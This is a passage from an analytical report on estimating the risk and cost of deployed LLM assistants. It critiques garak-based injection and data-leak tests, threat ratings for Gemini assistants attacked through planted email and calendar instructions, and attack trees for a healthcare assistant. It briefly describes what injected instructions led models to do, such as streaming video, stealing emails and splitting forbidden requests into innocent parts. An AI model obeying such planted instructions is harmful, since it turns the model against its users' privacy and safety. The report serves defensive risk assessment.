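| Attack generation (25) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Divergence (180) | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Simulated total | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Total by hand | $313,645 | $19,200 | $134,458 | $313,746 |
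| Return on control | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

The return on control is the saving for each dollar spent:

return on control = (expected loss without the control − expected loss with it) / cost of the control

The score for access control is its saving divided by its cost, ($313,712 − $18,966) / $30,000, or about 9.8. Because the cost isn't subtracted from the saving, a control has to score above 1 to save more than it costs.

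The guardrails' return of 0.05 is simulation noise. When calculated by hand, the total is $102 higher with guardrails than without them, because five more divergence tests succeeded. With 10,000 trials, a simulated total of this size is typically off by about $1,300, so chance could easily produce a "saving" of $1,456. The same noise appears in the personal-data row. Access control and redaction both stopped all 50 attacks, so their simulated losses should be equal, but they came out at $3,157 and $3,685.

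Moulton and colleagues gave every control the same cost, $30,000, so that returns would differ only because the controls' effects did. That is a fair way to compare effects, but it means the returns rank the controls exactly as the savings do. If access control cost $60,000, its return would fall to 4.91, below redaction's. It would still save more after costs, about $235,000 compared with $149,000 for redaction, so a company that could afford either should consider the net saving as well as the return.

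### Does the result hold up?

#### Attacks in a year

The simulation assumes one attack of each class and estimates how often that attack succeeds and what it costs. Of the four factors in the earlier formula for frequency, it supplies only p, the probability of the output. Moulton and colleagues describe the $30,000 as a yearly cost, so their returns make sense only if there is exactly one attack of each class a year and every success causes a loss.

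An assessor can also calculate how frequent attacks must be to justify a control. Access control saves $294,746 for each set of five attacks, so at $30,000 a year it pays for itself if such a set happens more than about once in ten years. Redaction pays for itself if one happens more than about once in six years. These thresholds still depend on the assumed losses, but they are more useful than the returns because a company can often say whether it expects attacks to be more frequent than the threshold, even when it can't estimate the exact number.

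With access control in place, the remaining expected loss is $18,966. If the set of attacks occurs once a year, a second control costing $30,000 could not pay for itself, even if it eliminated that loss.

#### What counts as a prompt injection

The prompt-injection tests in garak don't measure a loss. The reference pages describe the aim of each test as "attempt to make the model repeat a given string", and garak's detector, which scores the answers, counts a success whenever an answer contains that string. In the worked example from garak's *Prompt injection*, GPT-2, an older model, was asked to extract keywords from a text that contained an instruction to print a sentence. GPT-2 repeated the whole text, including the instruction, and the detector counted this as a success.

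GPT-2 gave the required string in about one in five attempts on the most successful of these tests, so it is surprising that a more recent model succeeded 500 times out of 500. The system's answers may have repeated the user's message, which would make every test a success. Moulton and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

A sentence that appears on the attacker's own screen causes no loss. The test shows that the model follows instructions it should ignore, which would matter a great deal if it could send e-mails or pay refunds, but this system could only answer questions. The average loss of $53,667 must therefore come from some further event that the tests didn't observe.

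A separate loss is easier to justify for latent injection, because the person who reads the answer isn't the attacker and may be misled. But garak scores these tests in a similar way, by looking for set strings in the output. Moulton and colleagues describe the divergence tests as also trying to make the model repeat a string. Three rows therefore have average losses of $73,667, $53,667 and $3,700 for much the same kind of output.

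#### Overlapping rows

The five rows are classes of attack, and one event can belong to several. If instructions buried in a document make the model reveal a social security number, the event is both a latent injection and a leak of personal data, so it adds to the total twice. The two injection rows also overlap, and *garak* (2024) lists tests for both direct and indirect injection under prompt injection.

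Both injection rows should be dropped if every loss from an injection is a leak that the personal-data row already covers, or if injections cause no loss at all. Calculated by hand without those rows, the totals are $186,873 without a control, $10,454 with access control and $7,686 with redaction. The returns are then 5.88 for access control and 5.97 for redaction, so access control's large lead disappears.

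Access control stopped 142 of the 160 latent injections, and redaction stopped none. Access control therefore regains its lead if just 5 percent of successful latent injections cause the assumed loss in addition to any leak. Its true lead could be anywhere from zero to the published figure.

#### Which tests make up a row

The success rate for a whole class depends on which tests the assessor includes. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a garak run in which the model Kimi-K2 failed 41 of 256 attempts on one latent-injection test. It also records 201 failures in 256 attempts on another test from the same class. With the average loss of $73,667, the first result gives an expected loss of about $12,000 and the second about $57,700. Neither is wrong, but their average would describe real attacks only if attackers used the two methods equally often.

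The expected loss also depends on the number of tests. With access control in place, none of the 50 attacks succeeded, but the personal-data row still has an expected loss of $185,000 × 1/52, or about $3,560. After 500 attacks without a success, it would be $185,000 × 1/502, or about $370. Even $370 is probably too high here, since the model could no longer see the records and can't have learned them in training because they were invented. An assessor who compares the remaining rows to decide what to fix next could spend money on a row only because it had the fewest tests.

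#### Losses that nobody counted

No row clearly measures availability. None of the tests checks whether an attack can stop the service, slow it down or run up its computing bill.

The controls can also reduce availability. Blocking access to personal data stops the system from answering legitimate questions about it, a loss that Moulton and colleagues didn't measure. A real access control would let authorised staff through, but it would also admit an attacker using a stolen staff account. If one attack in ten came from such an account, the expected loss from personal data would be about 0.1 × $181,442 + 0.9 × $3,558, or $21,300. This is six times the $3,558 calculated by hand for a complete block.

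It is also unclear why access control stopped all 500 prompt injections. Moulton and colleagues write in one place that the control only withholds documents and leaves the rest of the process unchanged, and in another that it denies or rewrites requests that fail the check. Refusing requests would explain the result more easily than withholding documents would, but 146 of the 180 divergence tests still succeeded, so the control can't have refused everything.

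#### What survives

Two findings hold despite these problems. First, withholding or redacting personal data stopped the leaks in these tests, from 50 successes in 50 to none. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6 percent for the new leak rate, which is still far below the original rate, and no choice of frequencies or losses reverses that comparison. Second, the guardrails, as configured, stopped none of the leaks or injections. This result is little guide to how guardrails with better rules would perform, and Moulton and colleagues suggest further tuning.

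The ranking of access control above redaction is plausible, but it depends on the cost of an injection and on how much useful work each control prevents. The $313,712 figure is not a yearly risk for any system. All the tests ran one small model, once per configuration, so the success rates are weak evidence about the larger models that companies now deploy.

### Taking the highest of four ratings

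*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) assessed the risk to users of Google's Gemini assistants from malicious instructions in e-mails, calendar invitations and shared documents. It adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the car industry, and rated 14 threats but did not add up the ratings.

Each threat receives four ratings, from negligible to critical, for its financial, operational, safety and privacy impact. The highest is the threat's overall impact rating. On the financial scale, a loss under $100 is minor, under $1,000 moderate, under $10,000 severe, and anything above that critical. On the safety scale, a threat to life is critical.

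Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover the equipment and expertise the attacker needs, when the attack is possible, what the attacker must know in advance, preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. Most of the threats scored

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which is above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". A grid then converts each pair of impact and likelihood into a risk level.

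Nassi and colleagues reassessed the threats assuming that Google had added defences, such as asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

| Risk level | Threats before | Threats after |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats they assessed were high to critical, although they list ten such threats out of 14, which is 71 percent. The four critical threats were secretly streaming video of the user, opening the windows of the user's home, stealing e-mails, and stealing data through a self-spreading attack.

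The improvement after the defences rests on judgement. The researchers estimated that an attacker would now need more expertise, better equipment, inside knowledge and months of preparation, which gives

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

The average score of 1.17 is just below 1.2, the boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33, and the six medium risks would become high. The researchers gave all five classes of threat the same six scores, although they matched one class with a single defence and others with five. Google deployed several defences after the researchers reported their findings, and says it validated them in internal tests, but the 1.17 doesn't come from those tests.

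#### What a maximum can show

Using a threat's highest rating in any category means that harms without a price still count. Opening someone's windows is rated negligible financially, severe for safety and critical for privacy, so it ranks among the most serious threats. An assessor who counted only money would put it near the bottom of the list or leave it out.

Overlap between threats also distorts separate ratings less than it would distort a sum. The self-spreading attack includes the theft of e-mails, so adding the two would count the stolen e-mails twice. When they are rated separately, both are critical and the overlap inflates neither rating. However, the percentage of threats at each level still depends on how finely the assessor divides the threats.

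But Google can't work out from these ratings how much to spend. A financial loss rated "critical" could be $20,000 or $4 million. An attack is rated "very likely" if it is easy for someone who wants to carry it out, and Nassi and colleagues also call this score "practicality". The score doesn't measure how many people will try, so two equally easy attacks get the same likelihood even if a thousand people attempt one each day and nobody ever attempts the other. To add up the harms, an assessor has to estimate how often people will try each attack, or at least admit that the number is missing.

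### Following paths to three goals

Hospital records can harm patients in different ways if they are false, leaked or unavailable. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, studied a model of a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They started from three goals an attacker might have, which roughly match the triad: interfering with medical procedures (integrity), leaking health records (confidentiality) and disrupting access (availability).

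They drew an attack tree for each goal, with the goal at the top and the steps that lead to it on the branches below. Some steps are alternatives, such as stealing a password or infecting a user's computer. Others must all be completed, such as gaining access to training data and having the hospital retrain the model on it.

They then scored four risks under the medical goal, multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5.

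| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information influencing another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi left out the scores for the other two goals for lack of space. The omission matters for the last risk in the table, in which information passes from one patient's session to another. This can mislead a doctor, which the impact of 3 reflects, but it also breaches the first patient's confidentiality, which the table doesn't score.

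Nagaraja and Bahsi base the likelihood of each harm on the most plausible attack path alone. For misdiagnosis, this is prompt injection, which needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. This method identifies which path to block first, but it doesn't account for the better chance of success an attacker has by trying several paths. They note that another path could become the main one once the hospital blocks prompt injection.

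#### Scoring each step

For the same assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, scored how easy each step would be. They looked for a known software flaw that resembled the step and took its exploitability from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS):

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors depend on where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. A simple attack over the internet that needs no privileges or user action has the maximum E, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If the attack is complex, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and E falls to 2.22.

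The tree uses the highest E when the attacker can choose between steps, since the attacker can take the easiest. It uses the lowest when several steps are all necessary, since the hardest step limits the attack. Impact is added only once, at the goal, so that the same damage is not counted at every step. Each goal has a high impact on one property and none on the other two, which adds 3.60. The easiest paths therefore score 3.60 + 3.89, rounded up to 7.5.

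Thirteen of the 15 paths score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi say this is because they chose paths that start from a network and need little effort, and because each goal has a single high impact. They warn that equal scores don't mean equal risks, and they use the scores mainly to compare defences.

Calculating the expected losses in money would separate these paths. Suppose manipulated treatment costs a hospital $2 million, a leak $300,000 and an outage $50,000, and each happens on average once every 50 years. The expected losses are then $40,000, $6,000 and $1,000 a year, even though all three harms could come from paths that score 7.5.

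#### Comparing defences along a path

The scores vary more once defences are in place. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four sets of defences against prompt injection aimed at medical advice, with costs on a scale from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

| Defences | Path exploitability | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect every way of reaching the prompt | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
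| Make the injection itself harder | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect every way in, and have a person approve important actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting only users' devices helps less because the attacker can still steal a password. This is useful to know before paying for the protection, but a list of outputs with yearly losses wouldn't show it.

The table also suggests that human approval adds nothing once the hospital has protected every way in. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid paying twice for the same protection, though they recommend approval as an extra safeguard for important actions. The result comes from taking the lowest score along the path. Suppose an attacker gets in 10 percent of the time and the injection then works 40 percent of the time. Then 4 percent of attacks succeed. If human approval halves the second figure, only 2 percent succeed, but the lower of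 the two probabilities is still 10 percent, so a rule that counts only the hardest step would show no benefit. The same method leaves out logging and alerts, which don't make a single attack harder but can reduce the loss from it, and so would lower L in a sum.

One of the rules can also make a defence look better than it is. When an attacker has several ways in, the difficulty of the next step depends on whether most of them are simple or complex, and a tie counts as complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this conservative, but it lowers the risk score. In their example, the attacker has two simple ways in, and the defender makes one of them complex. The next step's exploitability then falls from 2.84 to 1.62, although the attacker can still use the simple way in and gain the same access as before.

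Despite these problems, attack trees have two advantages over a sum. A hospital can draw one before it has built the assistant, when there are no logs to count and nothing to test. The trees also show which steps several harms share. For example, taking over a user's session can lead to both manipulated advice and leaked records, so a control on sessions reduces losses from both. An assessor working only from a list of outputs could credit the control with only one of these reductions.

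A sum is better for deciding whether a control is worth its price. Nagaraja and Bahsi's costs are only ranks, and a fall in the score from 7.5 to 5.3 has no dollar value. If protecting every entry point cost the hospital $200,000 a year, it could not tell whether that was worth paying without knowing how often these attacks happen and how much they cost, and neither number is in the trees.

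## How much risk does an incomplete list miss?

Moulton and colleagues, Nassi and colleagues, and Nagaraja and Bahsi all chose their lists of failures or threats in advance. A harm that isn't on a list is left out of the total. An assessor can search for missing entries and sometimes estimate how often unlisted harms occur, but can't show that a list is complete just by reading it.

### Why reading the list isn't enough

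The National Bureau of Standards could have its analysts work through an organisation's data files one by one. Burden and colleagues point out that a language model has far too many possible outputs for that. Analysts can't get a list of the kinds of output from the model's design either, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*).

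Harm also depends on facts outside the text. "Your parcel will arrive at 14 Mill Lane between two and three" is a good answer for most customers, but it is dangerous if the customer moved there to escape a violent partner who still knows the password to the account. A reviewer who sees only the sentence can't tell which case applies.

Outputs that are harmless individually can do damage together. Suppose the shop's telephone staff identify callers by their postcode, their last purchase and the last four digits of their bank card. An impostor gets one of these details from the assistant in each of three chats, then phones the shop and takes over the account. Shops print such details on receipts, so a reviewer might approve each reply on its own. With 30 kinds of harmless reply there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, too many for most teams to examine. The attack by Chen and colleagues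 exploits the same weakness by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts.

New tools add rows to the list too, because some harms require two tools together. An assistant can e-mail a customer record to a stranger only if it can both read such records and send e-mail. Five tools make ten pairs, and a sixth tool adds five more.

### Lists that grow too long

An assessor who worries about missing rows may keep adding them, which caused trouble for early users of loss expectancy. *III. RISK ANALYSIS*, an undated security text, says that multiplying probabilities by asset values and adding the results tends to produce a "sea of numbers that loses all real meaning".

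In *How Much Is Enough?*, a 2000 report from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Kevin Soo Hoo examined the history of these methods. In the abstract, he blames a "binary view of security" for trapping the first generation of risk modellers in assessment, disagreement and gridlock. Such a view would lengthen a list of threats because, if a system is either secure or insecure, a single unlisted threat is enough to make it insecure, and analysts never have a good reason to stop adding more.

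In a later article, also titled *How Much Is Enough?*, Soo Hoo recommends starting with a simple model and adding detail only where the analysis shows that it would matter. For the shop, this means studying the bulk leak, at $20,000 a year, before splitting the $3,000 row for stoppages into several causes. This keeps the list manageable, but it can't reveal a row nobody has thought of, because the analysis only covers rows already on the list.

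His own case study shows how missing losses can affect a decision. When he applied his model to public data, only the cheapest additional safeguards appeared worth buying. He called this conclusion very weak because many security experts agreed that the data understated computer crime.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists use statistics to estimate how many species they missed when sampling a rainforest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these statistics to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treats each input as an animal and the behaviour it triggers as the animal's species. An assessor can likewise treat each conversation as an animal and the kind of harm it causes as the species.

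Suppose the shop's staff read 10,000 conversations drawn at random from the logs. They find harm, usually trivial, in 300 of them, and sort the harms into 40 kinds. Twelve kinds occur once, six occur twice, and the other 22 occur more often.

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that haven't yet appeared. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and their estimate needs only two numbers:

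missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and n is the number of conversations. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version for cases where only some items are of interest. The shop needs this version because most of its conversations are harmless, and those count towards n but not f₁. For the shop, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent.

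To see why this works, suppose we remove one conversation at random from the sample of 10,000. The chance that it shows a kind of harm missing from the other 9,999 is 12 in 10,000, because 12 conversations show a kind that appears in no other. A new conversation should have about the same chance of showing a new kind of harm.

The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of unseen kinds:

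unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The shop gets 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds, so its 40 kinds would be about three quarters of the total. If many kinds occur once and few occur twice, most of the rare kinds have barely begun to appear, and the estimate is high.

Böhme also gives formulas for predicting how much further sampling would reveal. With u for the estimated number of unseen kinds, m more conversations should reveal

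new kinds = u × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × u + f₁))^m]

| Further conversations read | New kinds expected | Missing mass afterwards | Unlisted harms in 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 percent | 240 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 0.044 percent | 88 |
| 20,000 | 10.4 | 0.016 percent | 32 |
| 40,000 | 11.8 | 0.002 percent | 4 |

If staff can read 100 conversations an hour, they need 100 hours to read the first 10,000 extra conversations. The shop can compare the cost of that time with the value of finding seven or eight new rows.

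#### How accurate the estimates are

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the Good-Turing estimate to training data, where it uses the share of examples that occur once. The paper quotes a guarantee for independent samples from any distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 10,000 conversations and a 95 percent guarantee (γ = 0.05), this comes to 5.1 percentage points. The guarantee therefore rules out only a missing mass above about 5.2 percent, or more than 10,000 unlisted harms a year. To guarantee an error below 0.12 points, the shop would have to read about 18 million conversations.

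The error is usually much smaller than this worst case. A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, which gives about 0.05 percentage points here. The true missing mass is then probably between 0.02 and 0.22 percent, or 40 to 440 unlisted harms a year.

Chao's estimate is less secure and is best read as a minimum. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that, within one field of use, the number of known failure modes grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures sampled. If the shop's list grew at exactly that rate, each tenfold increase in the sample would add about 28 kinds (12 × ln 10). Such growth would also produce almost exactly the shop's counts of 12 and 6. The same data therefore fit both a list missing 12 kinds and a list that would gain 28 from the next 90,000 conversations, and more after that.

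Only a discovery curve, which shows how many kinds of failure an assessor has found after 100 failures, 200 failures and so on, could distinguish the two. *The Architecture of Errors* identifies measuring this curve within a single deployment as the missing test of its postulate. An operator with good logs could do this.

Software researchers use these estimators to decide when a list of categories is long enough. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) requires coverage above 95 percent and less than one estimated unseen category. Coverage is 1 − f₁/N, where N is the number of observations. The shop's 300 harmful conversations give a coverage of 1 − 12/300 = 96 percent, which meets the first requirement, but the estimate of 12 unseen kinds fails the second.

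#### Two lists instead of a sample

A shop that hasn't launched its assistant has no conversations to sample, but it could ask two teams to list the kinds of harm separately and then count the overlap. If one team lists 20 kinds, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's kinds. If it also found half of all kinds, its 15 are half of the total, which is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing.

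This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all kinds of harm are equally easy to think of. Two teams of security specialists would probably both list leaked passwords and both forget insults, so their lists would overlap heavily and the estimate would be too low. Comparing lists from a lawyer, a complaints clerk and a security specialist would be a better test.

### Frequency without loss

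With a missing mass of 0.12 percent, the shop can expect about 240 unlisted harms a year, but that figure doesn't show what they will cost. For a first estimate, the shop could use the average cost of the 12 kinds seen once. If those 12 occurrences cost $720 in total, an average of $60, then 240 similar ones would cost $14,400 a year.

The sample is unlikely to contain the harms that affect such an average most. Suppose one unlisted harm costs $4 million and has a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring in any conversation. The shop can expect it once in 50 years, an average loss of $80,000 a year, more than the $63,800 total for its five listed rows. But it adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the missing mass, and a sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

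If the loss from any single output is limited, the estimated number of unlisted harms gives a rough ceiling on their total cost. For example, if no output can cost more than $1,000, then 240 unlisted harms cost at most $240,000. Without such a limit, the total loss could be any size, even if unlisted harms are known to be rare.

#### What counts as a kind

The estimate also depends on how finely the staff sort the harms. If they merge the 12 kinds seen once into four broader kinds, each seen three times, f₁ and the estimated missing mass both fall to zero, although the conversations and the harms in them haven't changed. The zero means that new conversations will probably fit the broader kinds, but the losses within each kind may still differ widely. Staff should set the rules for sorting before they count, and put outputs with very different losses in separate kinds.

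They can also count only the harms they recognise. Böhme (2018) makes this point about fuzzers in *Assurance in Software Testing*. A fuzzer may trigger a flaw that lets an attacker gain extra privileges, but nobody notices unless there is a check for that flaw. The shop's biased vouchers would also go uncounted, because they show up only across many conversations.

#### Why attack tests don't fit

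Good and Turing's method assumes that every conversation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Deliberate attack testing breaks this assumption because testers choose each attempt based on the last one.

Suppose two testers each make 1,000 attempts against the same assistant and find the same 20 weaknesses. The first moves on as soon as an attack works, so she sees each weakness once. Her estimated missing mass is 20/1,000, or 2 percent, and Chao's estimate (which becomes f₁ × (f₁ − 1) / 2 when f₂ is zero) is 190 unseen kinds. The second repeats every successful attack several times to confirm it, so he sees no weakness exactly once, and this difference in working habits alone brings both of his estimates to zero.

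Some evidence suggests that adaptive testing need not ruin the estimates. Böhme tried the estimates on six open-source programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total by AFL, a fuzzer that adapts its inputs to what it has already found. Bias was reasonably low, and the estimates improved as the number of inputs grew. But AFL follows a fixed procedure and generates far more inputs than a human tester could, so the result is weak support for applying the formulas to a few hundred handmade attacks.

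In fuzzing, Böhme interprets an estimate from attack tests as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a fuzzer no better than the tester's, will discover something the tester missed. Even a sound estimate doesn't cover an attacker with better tools, and it isn't a rate for ordinary customers. The shop should keep the two samples separate, using random logs to estimate the missing mass and attack tests to find new rows.

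### Ways to shorten the list

#### Starting from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from losses that the operator can't accept. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, applies it to a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can each run to more than 100 pages. The analysis has four steps:

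1. Name a loss that must not happen.
2. Identify the hazardous states that could lead to it.
3. Find the behaviours of each component that could produce those states.
4. Set constraints that prevent the behaviours.

For the shop, the loss might be that a stranger obtains the customer file. The hazardous state is customer records in a message to an unverified address. The assistant can cause this by using an address that someone typed into the chat, and the e-mail tool can cause it by accepting any address it receives. A suitable constraint is that the tool sends records only to the address on the customer's account.

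That constraint works against every wording of the attack, including those nobody has imagined. The analysis also suits harmless outputs that combine to cause harm, because its designers built it for losses that occur even when every component works properly. In the impostor's case, the analyst would start from "a stranger takes over an account" and soon reach the telephone staff's three questions, which a review of the assistant's replies would not cover.

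STPA still depends on people to name the losses, so a team that forgets self-harm in the first step won't find it in the fourth. It also produces constraints, not frequencies, so the shop can't use it to calculate a total. It works best for finding rows and removing some of them before anyone starts counting.

#### Fixing the operating conditions

Khlaaf calls evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model intractable unless the assessor first defines where and how it will operate, because it has so many possible uses. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where a car's makers state the conditions in which it should work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Her version for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could enter, protected characteristics such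 as age and disability, and assets.

The shop could limit its assistant to logged-in customers who ask about their own orders, in English, by text. It could then remove the rows about photographs, telephone calls and medical advice from its list. But a written condition doesn't stop anyone from asking for medical advice, so the shop needs a filter that hands conversations outside the conditions to a person. If 2 percent of the 200,000 conversations fall outside the conditions and the filter catches 95 percent of those, it misses 200 a year. These need their own row because the shop has no list of what might happen in them.

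Khlaaf also considers security methods a poor starting point for this work, because threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, whereas a safety analysis has to address the harm the system could do to them. The objection applies to any list that uses only confidentiality, integrity and availability. Such a list counts whole categories of harm as zero, as the earlier example of insults showed.

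#### Searching systematically

Probabilistic risk assessment combines a systematic search for hazards with estimates of their probability and damage. The nuclear industry has long used it, and researchers adapted it for AI in 2025. The search matters most here, and a grid is a simple way to do it. The shop's assistant has four functions (reading orders, answering questions, sending e-mail and paying refunds), three kinds of people might use it (customers, impostors and staff), and the loss has four parts (C, I, A and H). The grid has 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 cells, and in each one the analyst must write either a harm or a reason there is none. At ten minutes per cell, that takes eight hours. A fifth function would add 12 cells.

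Khlaaf similarly asks assessors to consider every category in her scheme, even those in which they see no risk. The shop, for instance, could discover its biased vouchers by considering the category of protected characteristics, but would not have found them through any of the three original questions.

Even a full grid misses any harm that its headings leave out. The three sorts of people don't include a courier who reads the delivery notes, so no cell covers couriers. Nuclear regulators have kept sabotage out of their numerical safety goals because they had no basis for measuring its risk, so the method's record with accidents is little evidence of how well it works for deliberate attacks. When an assessor estimates only some of the cells, as SaferAI did by choosing representative scenarios, the sum leaves out the risk from the rest.

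#### Restricting tools and formats

Removing a tool prevents every harm that needs it, including harms nobody has listed. If the shop takes away the e-mail tool, the assistant can't send records, threats or malware by e-mail, and nobody has to estimate how often it would have done so.

Restricting the format of outputs has a similar effect. An order number field that accepts only four digits allows 10,000 outputs. If the assistant must choose from 200 approved answers about refunds, staff can read all 200 and check that none contains an insult or an invented policy. The assistant can still choose the wrong answer or give a valid order number that belongs to another customer, so both errors stay on the list.

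Limiting amounts caps the loss but doesn't change how often losses occur. With a limit of $500 in refunds a day, unwarranted refunds can't cost more than $182,500 a year, whatever causes the assistant to pay them.

These restrictions make the assistant less useful. If 3 percent of the shop's 20,000 yearly refund conversations need an answer that isn't among the 200 approved ones, and staff spend $8 of their time on each, the restriction costs $4,800 a year. The shop expects to lose $6,000 from wrong refund policies, so using only approved answers would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least four fifths of that loss.

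### What automated scanners cover

Automated scanners such as garak can report only failures that their prompts can trigger and their detectors can recognise, the same two limits that Böhme describes for fuzzers. The tests that Moulton and colleagues ran, for example, didn't check for an outage.

A scanner with detectors for 30 kinds of failure can't report any other kind, so the shop can't use the number of kinds seen only once in a scan to estimate what its list is missing, even if the scan ran thousands of prompts. If the scan finds no failures, the shop can put an upper limit on how often those 30 kinds occur with prompts like the scanner's, but it learns nothing about the other kinds on its list.

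General scanners also lack facts about the deployment. "You can return shoes within 60 days" is correct in one shop and a costly mistake in another, and a detector can't distinguish the two cases without the shop's policy. The same applies to a tool the shop built itself, or to an order number that belongs to the wrong customer. The shop would have to write its own tests for these rows, as Moulton and colleagues did for their store of personal data.

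People who explore the assistant freely are better at finding new kinds of harm, because they can notice something they weren't looking for. Once they describe a new kind, someone can write a detector for it, and the scanner can count it with little effort after every update.

### A reserve for unlisted harms

Since the list is probably incomplete, the shop may add a reserve for harms that aren't on it. The simplest reserve is a percentage of the listed total, say 25 percent, which is $15,950 on $63,800. This is hard to defend without evidence for the percentage, and the reserve grows when it should shrink. If an assessor finds a missing harm worth $8,000 a year, the list is more complete than before, but the reserve rises by $2,000, so a careless assessor with a short list gets a smaller reserve than a thorough one.

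The missing mass provides a better basis:

reserve = missing mass × conversations a year × average loss per unlisted harm

With the figures above, this is 0.0012 × 200,000 × $60 = $14,400. After the staff read another 10,000 conversations, the missing mass should fall to 0.044 percent, and the reserve to about $5,300 if the average loss stays the same. The harms they find in the meantime move out of the reserve and into rows of their own. (If they stayed in both, the shop would count them twice.)

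The shop can check the reserve against its own history. It could take the list as it stood on 1 January and add up the losses from the following year that didn't fit any row. If they came to $11,000, a reserve of $14,400 would have been about right and one of $2,000 far too small. Several years of such comparisons would be better evidence than any formula, provided that the assistant and its tools hadn't changed much. An operator without a history could start by building a list from the first three months of logs and testing it on the next three.

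A $4 million harm that occurs once in 50 years will almost certainly be missing from both the formula and the history. The shop could guess its probability, but a chance of 1 in 10 million per conversation adds $80,000 a year to the reserve, while 1 in 100 million adds $8,000. The shop couldn't afford a sample large enough to tell which is closer. Limiting what the assistant can do is better protection. If the assistant can open only one customer's record at a time, and no more than 50 an hour, the shop has reduced the largest possible leak without needing to know how it would happen.

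The reserve should appear on its own line, with its basis next to it, for example "$14,400: 12 kinds of harm seen once in 10,000 conversations, at $60 each; excludes losses above $10,000". A reader who disagrees with the $60 can then replace it. When the shop compares two models, it should calculate each reserve from the same number of conversations, because rarer harms are less likely to appear in a shorter record.
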